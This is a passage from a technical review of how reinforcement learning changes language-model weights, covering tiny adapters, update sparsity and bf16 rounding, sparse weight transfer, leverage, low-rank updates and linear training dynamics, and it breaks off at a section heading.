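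Within each model, more parameters generally raised the average score, though not consistently. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed more parameters than the other models. With 196 parameters, it scored slightly below the untrained model on MATH-500, so training may have failed to find good values for those parameters, rather than having too few to work with. With 100,352 parameters, it scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% after full training. That gap is only three problems, but it is consistent with harder problems needing larger updates.

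Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters, but reached 85% with 500. The researchers mention differences in architecture and pretraining as possible reasons, including that Qwen may have already seen similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best score. The researchers take this to suggest that models with trillions of weights could learn many tasks by training only a handful of parameters, but nobody has shown this.

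### The starting score is uncertain

The headline result is a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, but in the six-benchmark results, the same model rises from 88.2% to 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15.

The two results come from different training runs, one on GSM8K and one on the harder problems, but that can't explain why the untrained scores differ. Morris and colleagues say they took the untrained and fully trained figures in the second set from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of RLVR on ten base models. In that study, 88.2% is the score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B, before any instruction tuning. The untrained scores on the other five benchmarks also match, as do the scores after full training. So either Morris and colleagues trained their adapters on the base model and mislabelled it, or they compared adapters on the instruction-tuned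 model with results for the base model. In the second case, the shares of 66% and 87% are not meaningful. The problem doesn't affect Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the same base model in both studies.

The 76% has no such explanation and looks low. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 91.6% on GSM8K as released, about the same as the 13-parameter run after training. It also gives the model 75.5% on the full MATH test, while the 13-parameter run scored 74.6% on MATH-500, a subset of that test. The report lists Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 84.5% on GSM8K, close to the 85% it reached with 500 parameters.

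Differences in the test set-up could easily account for this. The reward requires an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, and training could fix the format with very few parameters. Scores also vary within the paper. In one side experiment, the 3B Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K after training 100 parameters, but in the main results it scored 76.0% with no training.

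The 13-parameter result may therefore mainly show that 26 bytes can restore the accuracy a model has under a better prompt or a more lenient grader. The 95% accuracy with 120 parameters is harder to explain this way, since it is more than three points above Alibaba's figure. Morris and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training may have changed only its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

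### Supervised fine-tuning at the same size

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLVR both started from the same 76%, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on whether that starting point is right. With 13 parameters, SFT reached 83% and RLVR 91%; with 120, they reached 84% and 95%. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters as RLVR to perform equally well.

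They attribute the gap to what they call signal separation, the idea that in RL the effect of incidental phrasing cancels out over many rewarded and penalised rollouts, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce that phrasing.

The cancellation follows from the same calculation that makes the effect of a coin toss average to zero. Even at this size, the adapter can hold a good solution, because RLVR found 13 values that score 91%. SFT could in principle have found the same values. It found different ones because its loss is lowest where the model best predicts the examples' tokens, and most of those tokens are wording. With a million parameters, training can both fit the wording and get the answers right, but with 13, a setting that improves one may worsen the other. On this reading, the two methods optimize for different targets, and the difference matters most when there are few parameters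 to adjust.

The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the text, since the SFT examples came from the dataset and the RL rollouts came from the model itself. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap is due to unfamiliar text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this might change the results.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes close to that experiment, but with larger adapters. It used four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. For each pair, it trained a rank-32 adapter on the base model to reproduce the RL-trained version's next-token probabilities on 100 randomly chosen problems. In all four pairs, the adapter matched the RL-trained version's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K, even though it had less than half a percent as many parameters as the base model and covered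 only the attention layers, where Thinking Machines Lab had found that adapters work less well. A target at every token therefore doesn't require a large update if the text comes from a model much like the one being trained. These adapters still had millions of parameters, so the result doesn't show what SFT of this kind could do with 13 parameters.

Signal separation also assumes that the reward determines which habits the adapter keeps. Qwen2.5 models improve more than other models under random rewards, so some of the gain might not require a correct reward. A TinyLoRA run with random rewards would settle this, but Morris and colleagues don't report one.

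### TinyLoRA on a robot

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, November 2026) applies the method to a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. It could already do the tasks, which include putting a bowl on a plate. Tcheng and Zhu trained adapters with 8 to 384 parameters to make the arm carry objects higher. The reward increased with carrying height if the arm completed its task, and a failure brought a penalty.

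The experiment used two of ten tasks for training and compared GRPO with an evolutionary search, which tries random variations of the parameters and moves towards those that score best. With 256 parameters, the search raised the arm's carrying height on the two tasks by 120 and 135 millimetres, while the arm still succeeded 92% of the time. On a similar task outside the training set, the arm carried the bowl 74 millimetres higher and succeeded 80% of the time. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect, and overriding the model's internal activations disrupted the tasks without consistently raising the height. Training only eight parameters raised the height by about five millimetres.

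These updates badly hurt performance on other tasks. On eight tasks left out of training, the arm succeeded in 96% of attempts before training, 24% after the search's 256-parameter update and 54% after GRPO's. A 64-parameter update from the search lowered success to 11%. Tcheng and Zhu could undo much of the damage by scaling the update down. When they multiplied GRPO's 256-parameter update by 0.6, half of the extra height remained and success on the eight tasks rose to 93%.

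Carrying height is a matter of style, so the experiment supports the idea that tiny adapters can change how a model does something it can already do, but it doesn't test whether they can teach new reasoning. It also shows that an update of a few hundred bytes can change behaviour drastically, and in ways nobody asked for. A small adapter may change a model less than full training does, but its size in bytes doesn't guarantee that.

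### What the 26 bytes leave out

Someone who receives the 13 numbers also needs the original model, the code that builds the adapter, and the seed for the random matrices. The frozen matrices U, Σ and V take up far more space than 26 bytes, but the receiver can compute them from the model, so the sender needn't transmit them. If general software libraries don't count toward the message's length, as in the definition by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the code might take a few hundred bytes. The full message would then be several times longer than the 13 numbers, but still extremely short.

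Choosing the settings adds a little more to the message length. At each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best average over three random seeds, a choice that takes at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. They also chose r = 2 and a way of sharing coefficients after trying alternatives, which adds a few bits per choice. These choices affect the scores more than the message length, because picking the best of several noisy results makes the chosen one look better than it is.

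The byte count also depends on the number format. For adapters under a kilobyte, Morris and colleagues got better results from 32-bit numbers than from twice as many 16-bit numbers, which take up the same number of bytes.

With these additions, a working adapter is also a program in the sense of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, so its length is an upper bound on the information needed to produce the measured gain. The bound applies only to the measured score, and a fully trained model may differ from the adapted one in ways that GSM8K doesn't measure.

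The bound can't be turned into an estimate of how much information full training writes into the weights, because many different models could probably score 91%. TinyLoRA searches a 13-dimensional slice of a space with billions of dimensions. The slice was fixed before training with no knowledge of the task, although it does use the strongest directions in the model's own weights. Searching it is like drawing a straight line across a room in a random direction. The line will almost certainly miss a thin wire but will usually hit a wall, because the line's one dimension and the wall's two add up to the room's three. If the slice contains a model that scores 91%, then such models probably form an enormous set that extends in almost every direction. Morris and colleagues connect their results to earlier research on this idea, known as intrinsic dimension.

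Full training can stop anywhere in that set. Noise from the sampled text can move the weights far within it without changing the score. To learn what full training changes in the weights, one has to compare them before and after training.

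## How many stored weights change, and the part played by rounding

The simplest comparison of a model before and after training counts the weights that stayed the same. For n weights with old values θ⁰ and new values θ¹, Mukherjee and colleagues define the update sparsity as

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights where θ¹ᵢ ≠ θ⁰ᵢ) / n

The study counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged in ten models that other groups had released. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still shared 86.0% of its weights with its base model after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

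Six of the ten models were trained with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers. The four that trained on their own samples ranged from 68.5% to 86.0%. The changes were scattered evenly, as described earlier, except in the layer normalisation weights, which rescale a layer's inputs and hardly changed.

The source of the training text seemed to matter most. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference. These comparisons rely partly on public models with different or unknown training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the text's source.

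Mukherjee and colleagues also tracked the weights across 21 saved copies of a model from one training run. The run used PRIME, a method that adds rewards for intermediate steps to the reward from the checker. About 20% of the weights ended up different, 8% changed and then changed back, and 72% never changed. They called the last group untouched and concluded that RL concentrates its changes in a small subnetwork.

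### Retraining only the weights that changed

If the subnetwork is real, different runs should change similar sets of weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data and algorithm also differed, PRIME changed 59% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then trained a model normally and noted which weights changed. They repeated the training from the same starting weights, with the same data and settings, but froze the weights that had not changed the first time. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the full run 69.8%. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9% over five tests and the full run 40.3%. Freezing did not visibly lower the scores, but the differences are too small to show that it raised them.

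The two runs also ended with nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this agreement was guaranteed, because weights that didn't change in the first run were frozen in the second and so kept their starting values in both. If these runs were as sparse as the released DPO and PRIME models, the frozen weights made up about 81% and 77% of the total, and roughly 68% and 59% of the trainable weights reached the same value in both runs.

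All the weights matched under a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but that is a weak test because a weight near 0.01 can move to the next value its number format allows, about 0.00006 away, and still count as matching.

### How 16-bit storage hides small steps

The usual 16-bit format for model weights, bf16, has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 1/64 (0.0156) and 1/32 (0.0313), these values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight of 0.02 is therefore stored as 0.020020, and the nearest other values are 0.019897 and 0.020142.

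Most language-model training uses the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, each step is about as long as the learning rate, however small the gradient is. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003 for its main measurements. At that rate, a weight stored as 0.020020 needs about 20 steps in one direction before it rounds to a different value, because it has to move 0.00006, half the distance to the next value that can be stored.

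The software determines whether small steps can add up. The standard set-up keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which the optimiser updates, and rounds it to bf16 whenever the model runs. Small steps then accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes. If the software updates bf16 weights directly, it loses any step too small to change the bf16 value. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), such training needs a larger learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

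A rough calculation shows how this could produce the observed sparsity even when the optimiser moves every weight at every step. Suppose each step moves a weight up or down at random. After 400 steps of 0.000003, a weight is typically √400 × 0.000003 = 0.00006 from its starting point, and about a third of weights near 0.02 would have reached a new stored value. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the typical distance is 0.00002, and fewer than one in a hundred of these weights would have reached a new stored value. Smaller weights change more easily because their stored values are closer together.

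Rounding could also explain why the layer normalisation weights rarely change. These weights typically start pretraining at 1, where neighbouring storable values are 0.004 to 0.008 apart. If they stay near 1, changing a stored weight would take more than 600 steps in the same direction.

### Remeasuring with a test suited to bf16

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit a format whose spacing depends on the size of the number. A weight could double from one millionth to two millionths and still count as unchanged. In the appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues, a tolerance a thousand times stricter lowers the share of unchanged weights from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in DeepSeekMath. *Sparsity Curse* still used the looser tolerance in June 2026.

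Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged if the difference is at most a thousandth of its size. Two different bf16 values always differ by more than that, so this amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. Their results include:

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 18.8% |
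| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long RLVR run, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR, mathematics | 91.7% |

Across all the RLVR models in the paper, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged. The two 14B models are the most useful comparison because they share a base model and do about equally well on mathematics. RLVR still left far more weights unchanged than SFT did, so the old tolerance does not fully explain the difference.

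Rounding nevertheless accounts for much of the sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that more steps were large enough to change the stored weights, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored at 32 bits, with no improvement in task performance.

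Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many weights change in a single training step. They used GRPO to train five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero, but about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. They attribute this to most weights being too large for one step to change them after rounding. Depending on the model, 95% to 98% of weights were larger than 0.00077, and above that size, rounding is likely to erase a typical step at their learning rate.

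The start of training provided a natural test of how the learning rate affects the share of unchanged weights. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, and the share fell from nearly 100% to its lowest point just as the rate reached its full value. The share then rose again as Adam's running averages settled.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats directly, using GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. These are the shares of weights that changed between one transfer of weights to the rollout machines and the next:

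| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| fp16 (finer than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 | 0.07% |

The same training therefore looks almost completely dense or almost completely sparse, depending on how the computer stores the weights.

### What "unchanged" means

RL therefore leaves most of the stored weights unchanged, even though those weights receive gradients. Both the rollouts and the released model typically use bf16 weights, so a change lost in rounding has no effect on what they compute.

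Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Their software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so small steps in a consistent direction would eventually change the stored bf16 value. A weight stays unchanged if its steps mostly cancel or are too few to take it past the rounding boundary. This fits Shiromani's measurements, in which RLVR moved Olmo 3's weight vector by at most 0.15% of its length, whereas a single bf16 weight has to move by 0.2% to 0.4% of its own size for its stored value to change.

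They also found that different runs changed similar sets of weights. In one layer of a 1.5B model, they compared five RLVR runs with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. The average was about 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

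Some of this overlap probably also comes from rounding. Every run starts from the same weights, and the small ones are the easiest to change each time, so the overlap expected by chance is too low a baseline. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fell on small weights more often than chance would predict. This problem with the baseline also applies to the overlap between subnetworks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. Weight size alone doesn't obviously explain the stripes, though, and Zhu and colleagues attribute them to structure left by pretraining.

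Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that changing few weights might be why RL damages a model's other abilities less than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several possible predictors of this forgetting and found that the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task tracked it consistently, while neither the sparsity nor the size of the weight change did.

### A different optimiser changes far fewer weights

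Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser than Adam, multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so a weight with a tiny gradient gets a tiny update. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that SGD works well for RLVR, despite its reputation for training large language models badly.

Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems changed 8.7% of the weights with AdamW and about 0.01% with SGD. The average score over six benchmarks was 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD when answers were limited to about 3,000 tokens, and 69.5% and 70.0% when the limit was about 8,000. On a 1.7B model, SGD did better than AdamW at the shorter limit and worse at the longer one. The six benchmarks include two years of AIME, so small differences between the averages mean little.

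Two runs can thus reach the same scores while one changes hundreds of times as many weights as the other. The count depends heavily on the optimiser, the learning rate and the number format, so it is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

SGD's result still gives an upper bound on how many stored weights need to change, since changing about one in ten thousand can be enough for the full measured gain, at least on these benchmarks. *Do We Need Adam?* reports similar sparsity in programming and on a set of synthetic puzzles, where SGD changed between 0.06% and 0.16% of the 1.7B model's weights.

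### Sending only the changes

Large RL systems often generate rollouts on one group of machines and train on another. The trainer has to keep sending updated weights to the rollout machines, or they will generate rollouts with outdated ones. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run spread across several locations in which sending a 32B model took 14 minutes on average.

PULSESync compares the new bf16 weights with the previous ones and sends only the positions and new values of those that changed. The receiver overwrites the old values and has an exact copy of the new weights. Updates too small to change a bf16 weight after rounding remain in the trainer's master copy, and the weight's new value is sent later if they add up to enough to change it.

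In a live system on the public internet, the average update for a 7B model was 108 megabytes, about 1/130 of the model's full 14 gigabytes. The models learned normally, gaining about 50 percentage points on held-out mathematics and programming problems.

Several training machines can also work in parallel and combine their results. The values they exchange must stay at 32 bits because they feed into further optimisation. A second method, PULSELoCo, uses the bf16 test to decide which values to send and saves the rest for a later round. Each machine sent between 3.6% and 5.2% of its values per round, and the final models did as well as models trained with a method that sends every value.

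Hu and colleagues extended the measurements to much larger models. In four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of the bf16 weights were unchanged at each transfer. In the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the unchanged share rose above 99.5% within a few transfers. Sending only the changes reduced the data by a factor of 60 to 101 after compression. Hu and colleagues also list Composer 2, a model of about a terabyte from the coding-tool company Cursor, as using sparse transfers. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025, and outsiders can't repeat the count on the closed flagship models of 2026 because they can't download the weights.

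The changed weights are scattered, so a system can't save much by skipping whole matrices. In the 30B model, about 94% of the matrices and other weight arrays contained at least one change at each transfer. But by the tenth transfer, about 72% of the changes in a typical matrix were at positions that had changed before. Rounding might also contribute to this repetition, since a weight that has just crossed a rounding boundary is still close to it and can easily cross back.

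### How much information the positions could hold

The earlier figure of 3.3 billion bits for listing a tenth of seven billion weights comes from a general formula. If k of n weights change, the number of bits needed to say which ones is about

log₂ (number of ways to choose k from n) ≈ n · H(k/n)

where H is the entropy formula used earlier for the checker's marks. With 20% of seven billion weights changed, H(0.2) is 0.72, and the positions take about 5 billion bits, or 630 megabytes. The rewards in DeepSeek's run could supply at most about a thousandth of that. The positions could hold the most information, seven billion bits, if half the weights changed. An update that leaves 80% of the weights alone can therefore still hold 72% of the maximum in its positions, before counting the new values.

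The positions of the changed weights could hold five billion bits, but that figure doesn't measure how much the model learned from the checker. Most of the pattern comes from the starting weights, the prompts and the randomness in the sampled text, which a receiver could reproduce by repeating the run.

PULSESync's updates illustrate the difference. An update of 108 megabytes is 864 million bits, and it covers at most about eight training steps. At Miahi and Belilovsky's batch size, eight steps involve about 4,100 rollouts. Their reward also gave partial credit for things like format, so each rollout could supply more than one bit, but the total would still be far less than 864 million bits. The update is long because it saves the receiver from repeating those eight steps.

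An SGD update takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical Adam update, and the resulting models get about the same benchmark scores. If SGD changes 0.02% of eight billion weights, recording their positions takes about 22 million bits, or 2.7 megabytes, and the new values add to this.

It is even possible to choose the positions before training starts, as Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) show in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. They rank each weight θᵢ by its Fisher information:

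Fᵢ = E[ (∂ log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θᵢ)² ]

The average runs over answers that the model itself writes, so Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's own output is to that weight. It doesn't depend on any reward. For RL on the model's own answers, they prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[A²] · √Fᵢ

where A is the reward minus its average for the problem. A weight with low Fisher information therefore has a small expected gradient. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. This is compatible with nearly all gradients being non-zero, because their sizes vary so much.

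Zhang and colleagues then froze all but the highest-ranked weights and trained the model with a variant of GRPO. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of full training's gain on MATH-500, and training 5% gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse, so the choice of weights matters. But the base model and some prompts are enough to determine that choice, so a receiver with both could work out the positions and would only need to be sent the new values.

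## How far the weights move and in which directions

A count of changed weights treats a tiny change and a large one alike. Relative displacement measures the size of the change instead. For old weights θ⁰ and new weights θ¹, it is

‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖ / ‖θ⁰‖

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Shiromani measured it for public models from four families. The right-hand column gives the leverage of each update, its effect on next-token predictions relative to that of a random change of the same size.

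| Training stage | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 37% to 38% | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| SFT | 15% to 16% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| RLVR from the base model | 0.06% to 0.15% | 388 to 1,508 |
| DPO | about 0.01% to 0.1% | 378 to 22,570 |

Verma found similar distances on a much smaller budget. Full RLVR training moved a 14B Qwen model by about 0.10%, and training a LoRA adapter moved a 32B one by about 0.015%. (The book's percent signs make these two overall figures a hundred times smaller, but its figures for separate parts of the model fit only the larger values.) No weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its weight matrix. Verma takes this as evidence against the small subnetwork that Mukherjee and colleagues described, and says that such a subnetwork appears only at a much looser threshold, but their threshold was tighter.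 For weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's cut-off is 0.0002, twenty times theirs, so a weight could easily count as changed under their threshold but not under Verma's.

How far the weights move also depends on the training settings. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average update length of 0.01 for RL and 10.75 for SFT, but the SFT run used ten times the learning rate of the RL run.

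A small change in the weights can still hurt performance. The weights of Verma's 14B model moved by only a thousandth of their norm, but its AIME score in thinking mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%.

### Leverage

To compare a model's predictions before and after an update, Shiromani uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a small weight change Δ, the divergence at one position in a text is approximately

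KL ≈ ½ · Var(JΔ)

Here JΔ lists how much Δ raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token, before the model converts scores to probabilities. The variance weights each token by its probability. Raising every score equally would not change the probabilities, so only differences in how much the tokens' scores change matter.

Doubling the length of Δ quadruples this quantity. Shiromani therefore averages it over 51,000 tokens of web, chat, mathematics and code text, and divides by the squared displacement:

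c(Δ) = average of ½ · Var(JΔ) / (relative displacement)²

leverage = c(Δ) / c(random change of the same size)

The effect grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a random change would need to be about 26 (√700) times as long to match an update with a leverage of 700. At that leverage, an RLVR run that moves the weights by 0.1% has roughly the same effect as a random change of 2.6%.

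SFT still changes the predictions more in total. By the same arithmetic, a 15% move with a leverage of 5.5 has the same effect on the predictions as a random change of about 35%. SFT's KL divergence would then be well over a hundred times that of the RLVR run, but the SFT figure is rough because the formula holds only for small moves.

A short move can have a large effect because the effects of individual weight changes add up. If a million weight changes each shift a token's score by the same tiny amount in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is about a thousand times a single shift. If they all shift the score in the same direction, the total is a million times a single shift. Shiromani tested this by keeping the size of every weight's change but randomising its sign. The real RLVR updates from the base model had 354 to 1,226 times the effect of the randomised ones. Most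 of their effect therefore comes from the combination of signs, not from changing especially sensitive weights.

This coordination also makes the update redundant. Suppose someone keeps each entry of the update with probability p, sets the rest to zero, and divides the survivors by p to make up for the loss. The resulting error, as a share of the update's own effect on the predictions, should be about

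(1 − p) / (p · s)

where s is the leverage relative to scrambled signs. For the RLVR stage of a one-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, s is 474. With a random 1% of the entries, the formula predicts an error of 21%, and the measured error was 22%. With 10% of the entries it was 2%. SFT updates, with s near 3, already fail at 10%. A pseudorandom seed can specify which entries to keep, so most of this RLVR update's effect fits into a hundredth of its entries. The test measured predictions on general text, however, not accuracy on mathematics.

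SFT has lower leverage than RLVR partly because it moves the weights farther. In Shiromani's own experiments, SFT began with high leverage and lost it as the weights moved. When an SFT run on a 7B Qwen model had moved the weights as far as the public RLVR runs had, the RLVR updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times its leverage. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is far smaller than the hundredfold one in the table. GRPO runs on a small Qwen model kept a steady leverage of 200 to 320, although they lasted only 150 steps. DPO, which needs no checker, reaches higher leverage than RLVR, so high leverage isn't a sign of learning to reason.

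Pretraining can still teach a model something when leverage is near 1. Over 814 steps of Olmo 3's pretraining, leverage was 4 to 15 on prose and about 750 on mathematics. On prose, it fell to around 1 over stretches of 30,000 steps or more. Shiromani attributes this fall to noise from the random choice of training text, which builds up in every direction until it swamps the useful part of the movement.

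### Full rank and one strong direction

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL update matrices have, on average, 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' finding that a single direction per matrix is enough to reproduce nearly all of the improvement from RL.

A small matrix shows how both can be true:

```
1.01  1.00  1.00
1.00  1.01  1.00
1.00  1.00  1.01
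```

Without the extra 0.01 on the diagonal, all three rows would be identical and the rank would be 1. With it, no row is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 3, the maximum. But the singular values, which give the strength of each direction, are 3.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Rank counts every direction whose strength is not exactly zero, so almost any update will have full rank after thousands of noisy training steps.

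A large matrix has so many weak directions that together they can outweigh the strongest one. If one direction is 13 times as strong as each of 4,095 others, it makes up only a fifth of the matrix's length. Cai and colleagues measured a similar share in the RL update, where the leading direction accounted for 19.3% of the length, or under 4% of the squared length. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found the same pattern in almost every layer they examined, with one large singular value followed by many smaller ones that together account for nearly all of the squared length.

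The leading term of the update has only 19.3% of the update's length. In the main experiment, Cai and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of each update matrix, kept only the leading term, and scaled it up to the length of the original update, which meant multiplying it by about five. They then added the result to the base model, which reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

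Dividing one accuracy by another overstates how well the method works, because a model that had learned little could still score well. Qwen3-8B, for example, already had 76% of its final average accuracy after a tenth of its training. Cai and colleagues also trained a model to play a simple form of poker, which is a better test because the model won only 3% of games early in training. Fully trained, it won 65%, and the version with one stretched direction per matrix won 62%. The finding therefore holds, at least for these tasks.

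Stretching the leading direction creates a different update from the one training produced, though the two reach similar scores. Performance rose quickly as Cai and colleagues lengthened the direction and levelled off at about 70% of the full update's length. Ye and colleagues say the direction would be too weak to take effect without stretching. Several of the next-strongest directions also improved reasoning when tested alone, though by less. In the trained model, the gain probably comes from many directions together.

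Models trained with SFT kept only 2.5% of their accuracy on MATH-500 after the same procedure. Cai and colleagues conclude that a dominant direction is characteristic of RL. But their SFT update was about a thousand times as large as the RL one, and the part along its leading direction had to be scaled up thirteenfold. Moving the weights that far in one direction could break a model whatever the update's structure, so the difference between SFT and RL may be due as much to the size of the updates as to their structure.

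Ye and colleagues tested whether the tail of the update is useful. In one experiment, they trained models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and every ten steps replaced the update with its leading direction, scaled up. Training reward was clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on new puzzles was only slightly lower. They suggest that the tail mainly helps the model fit its training problems.

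Ye and colleagues also applied the replacement once to finished models. Four models trained only with RLVR then scored about 2 to 7 points lower on nearly every test of general knowledge, instruction-following and safety. They conclude that the tail preserves these abilities, but a base model keeps its knowledge without a tail. The damage could instead come from stretching the leading direction. Comparing the replacement with a random weight change of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

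A strong leading direction can also be unrelated to reasoning. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) examines the output head, the last matrix in the model, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. When training weighted failures more heavily than successes, the head's update stayed close to rank 1. Its leading direction moved the scores of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary the same way, including Thai and Russian tokens, even though the model was trained to write code. With more balanced weighting, the update gradually spread over more directions. Given 100 attempts at each programming problem, the failure-weighted model solved 60.5% of the problems, compared with 62.5% for a standard variant of GRPO.

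Kazakov and Javat report a similar pattern in their experiments. In the high-rank adapters that collapsed, the updates were concentrated in relatively few directions, while in the adapters that kept working they were spread more widely. They hypothesize that this concentration caused the collapse.

### Training in a nearly straight line

Cai and colleagues also found that the leading direction changes steadily over training and almost linearly with accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training and computed R², the share of the variation that the line explains. Most R² values were close to 0.8 for RLVR and 0.4 for SFT on the same base model.

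The baseline for these figures is about 0.44, the average R² of a straight line fitted to a pure random walk, so the SFT weights show no more trend than chance would produce. The RLVR weights do show a trend, and it persisted with other models, algorithms and batch sizes. It also persisted with a tenfold higher learning rate and with SGD in place of AdamW, so neither tiny steps nor the optimiser's averaging can explain it.

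The GRPO formula suggests a reason. Let p be the model's success rate on a problem. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), and using the fact that ∇ log p(y | x; θ) averages to zero over the model's own answers, the expected gradient becomes

√(p / (1 − p)) · v

where v is the average of ∇ log p(y | x; θ) over correct answers only. As long as the model stays close to where it started, v hardly changes. The factor in front only sets the speed, and it stays between 0.5 and 2 while the success rate is between 20% and 80%. Training therefore keeps pushing towards what the model's correct answers had in common at the start.

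Wang and colleagues argue that noise in the reward helps keep the path straight. Each reward applies to every token in an answer, good or bad, so only frequent patterns survive the averaging. When they added artificial noise to SFT, its R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, then fell as the noise increased further. Noise may therefore contribute, but it didn't make SFT as linear as RLVR.

If the path is straight, one should be able to skip part of it. The researchers took the weights at the start and at step 300 and extended the line between them:

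W(t) = W(0) + (t / 300) · (W(300) − W(0))

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until about t = 900 and then fell, because small errors in the direction grow with distance. Alternating 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones gave better results. The model passed 38% after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach that level.

Cai and colleagues extrapolated from the first 40% of training. With one algorithm, this gave an average of 53.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 46.3% without extrapolation and 53.4% after full training. With two other algorithms, the extrapolated results were about two points below full training. Cai and colleagues fitted their line to accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, so the comparison on that benchmark is not independent.

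These results matter more for the length of the shortest message than how far the weights move. Where extrapolation works, the early steps fix the direction, and one more number, the distance to move in that direction, can replace much of the later training.

### The three-gate theory

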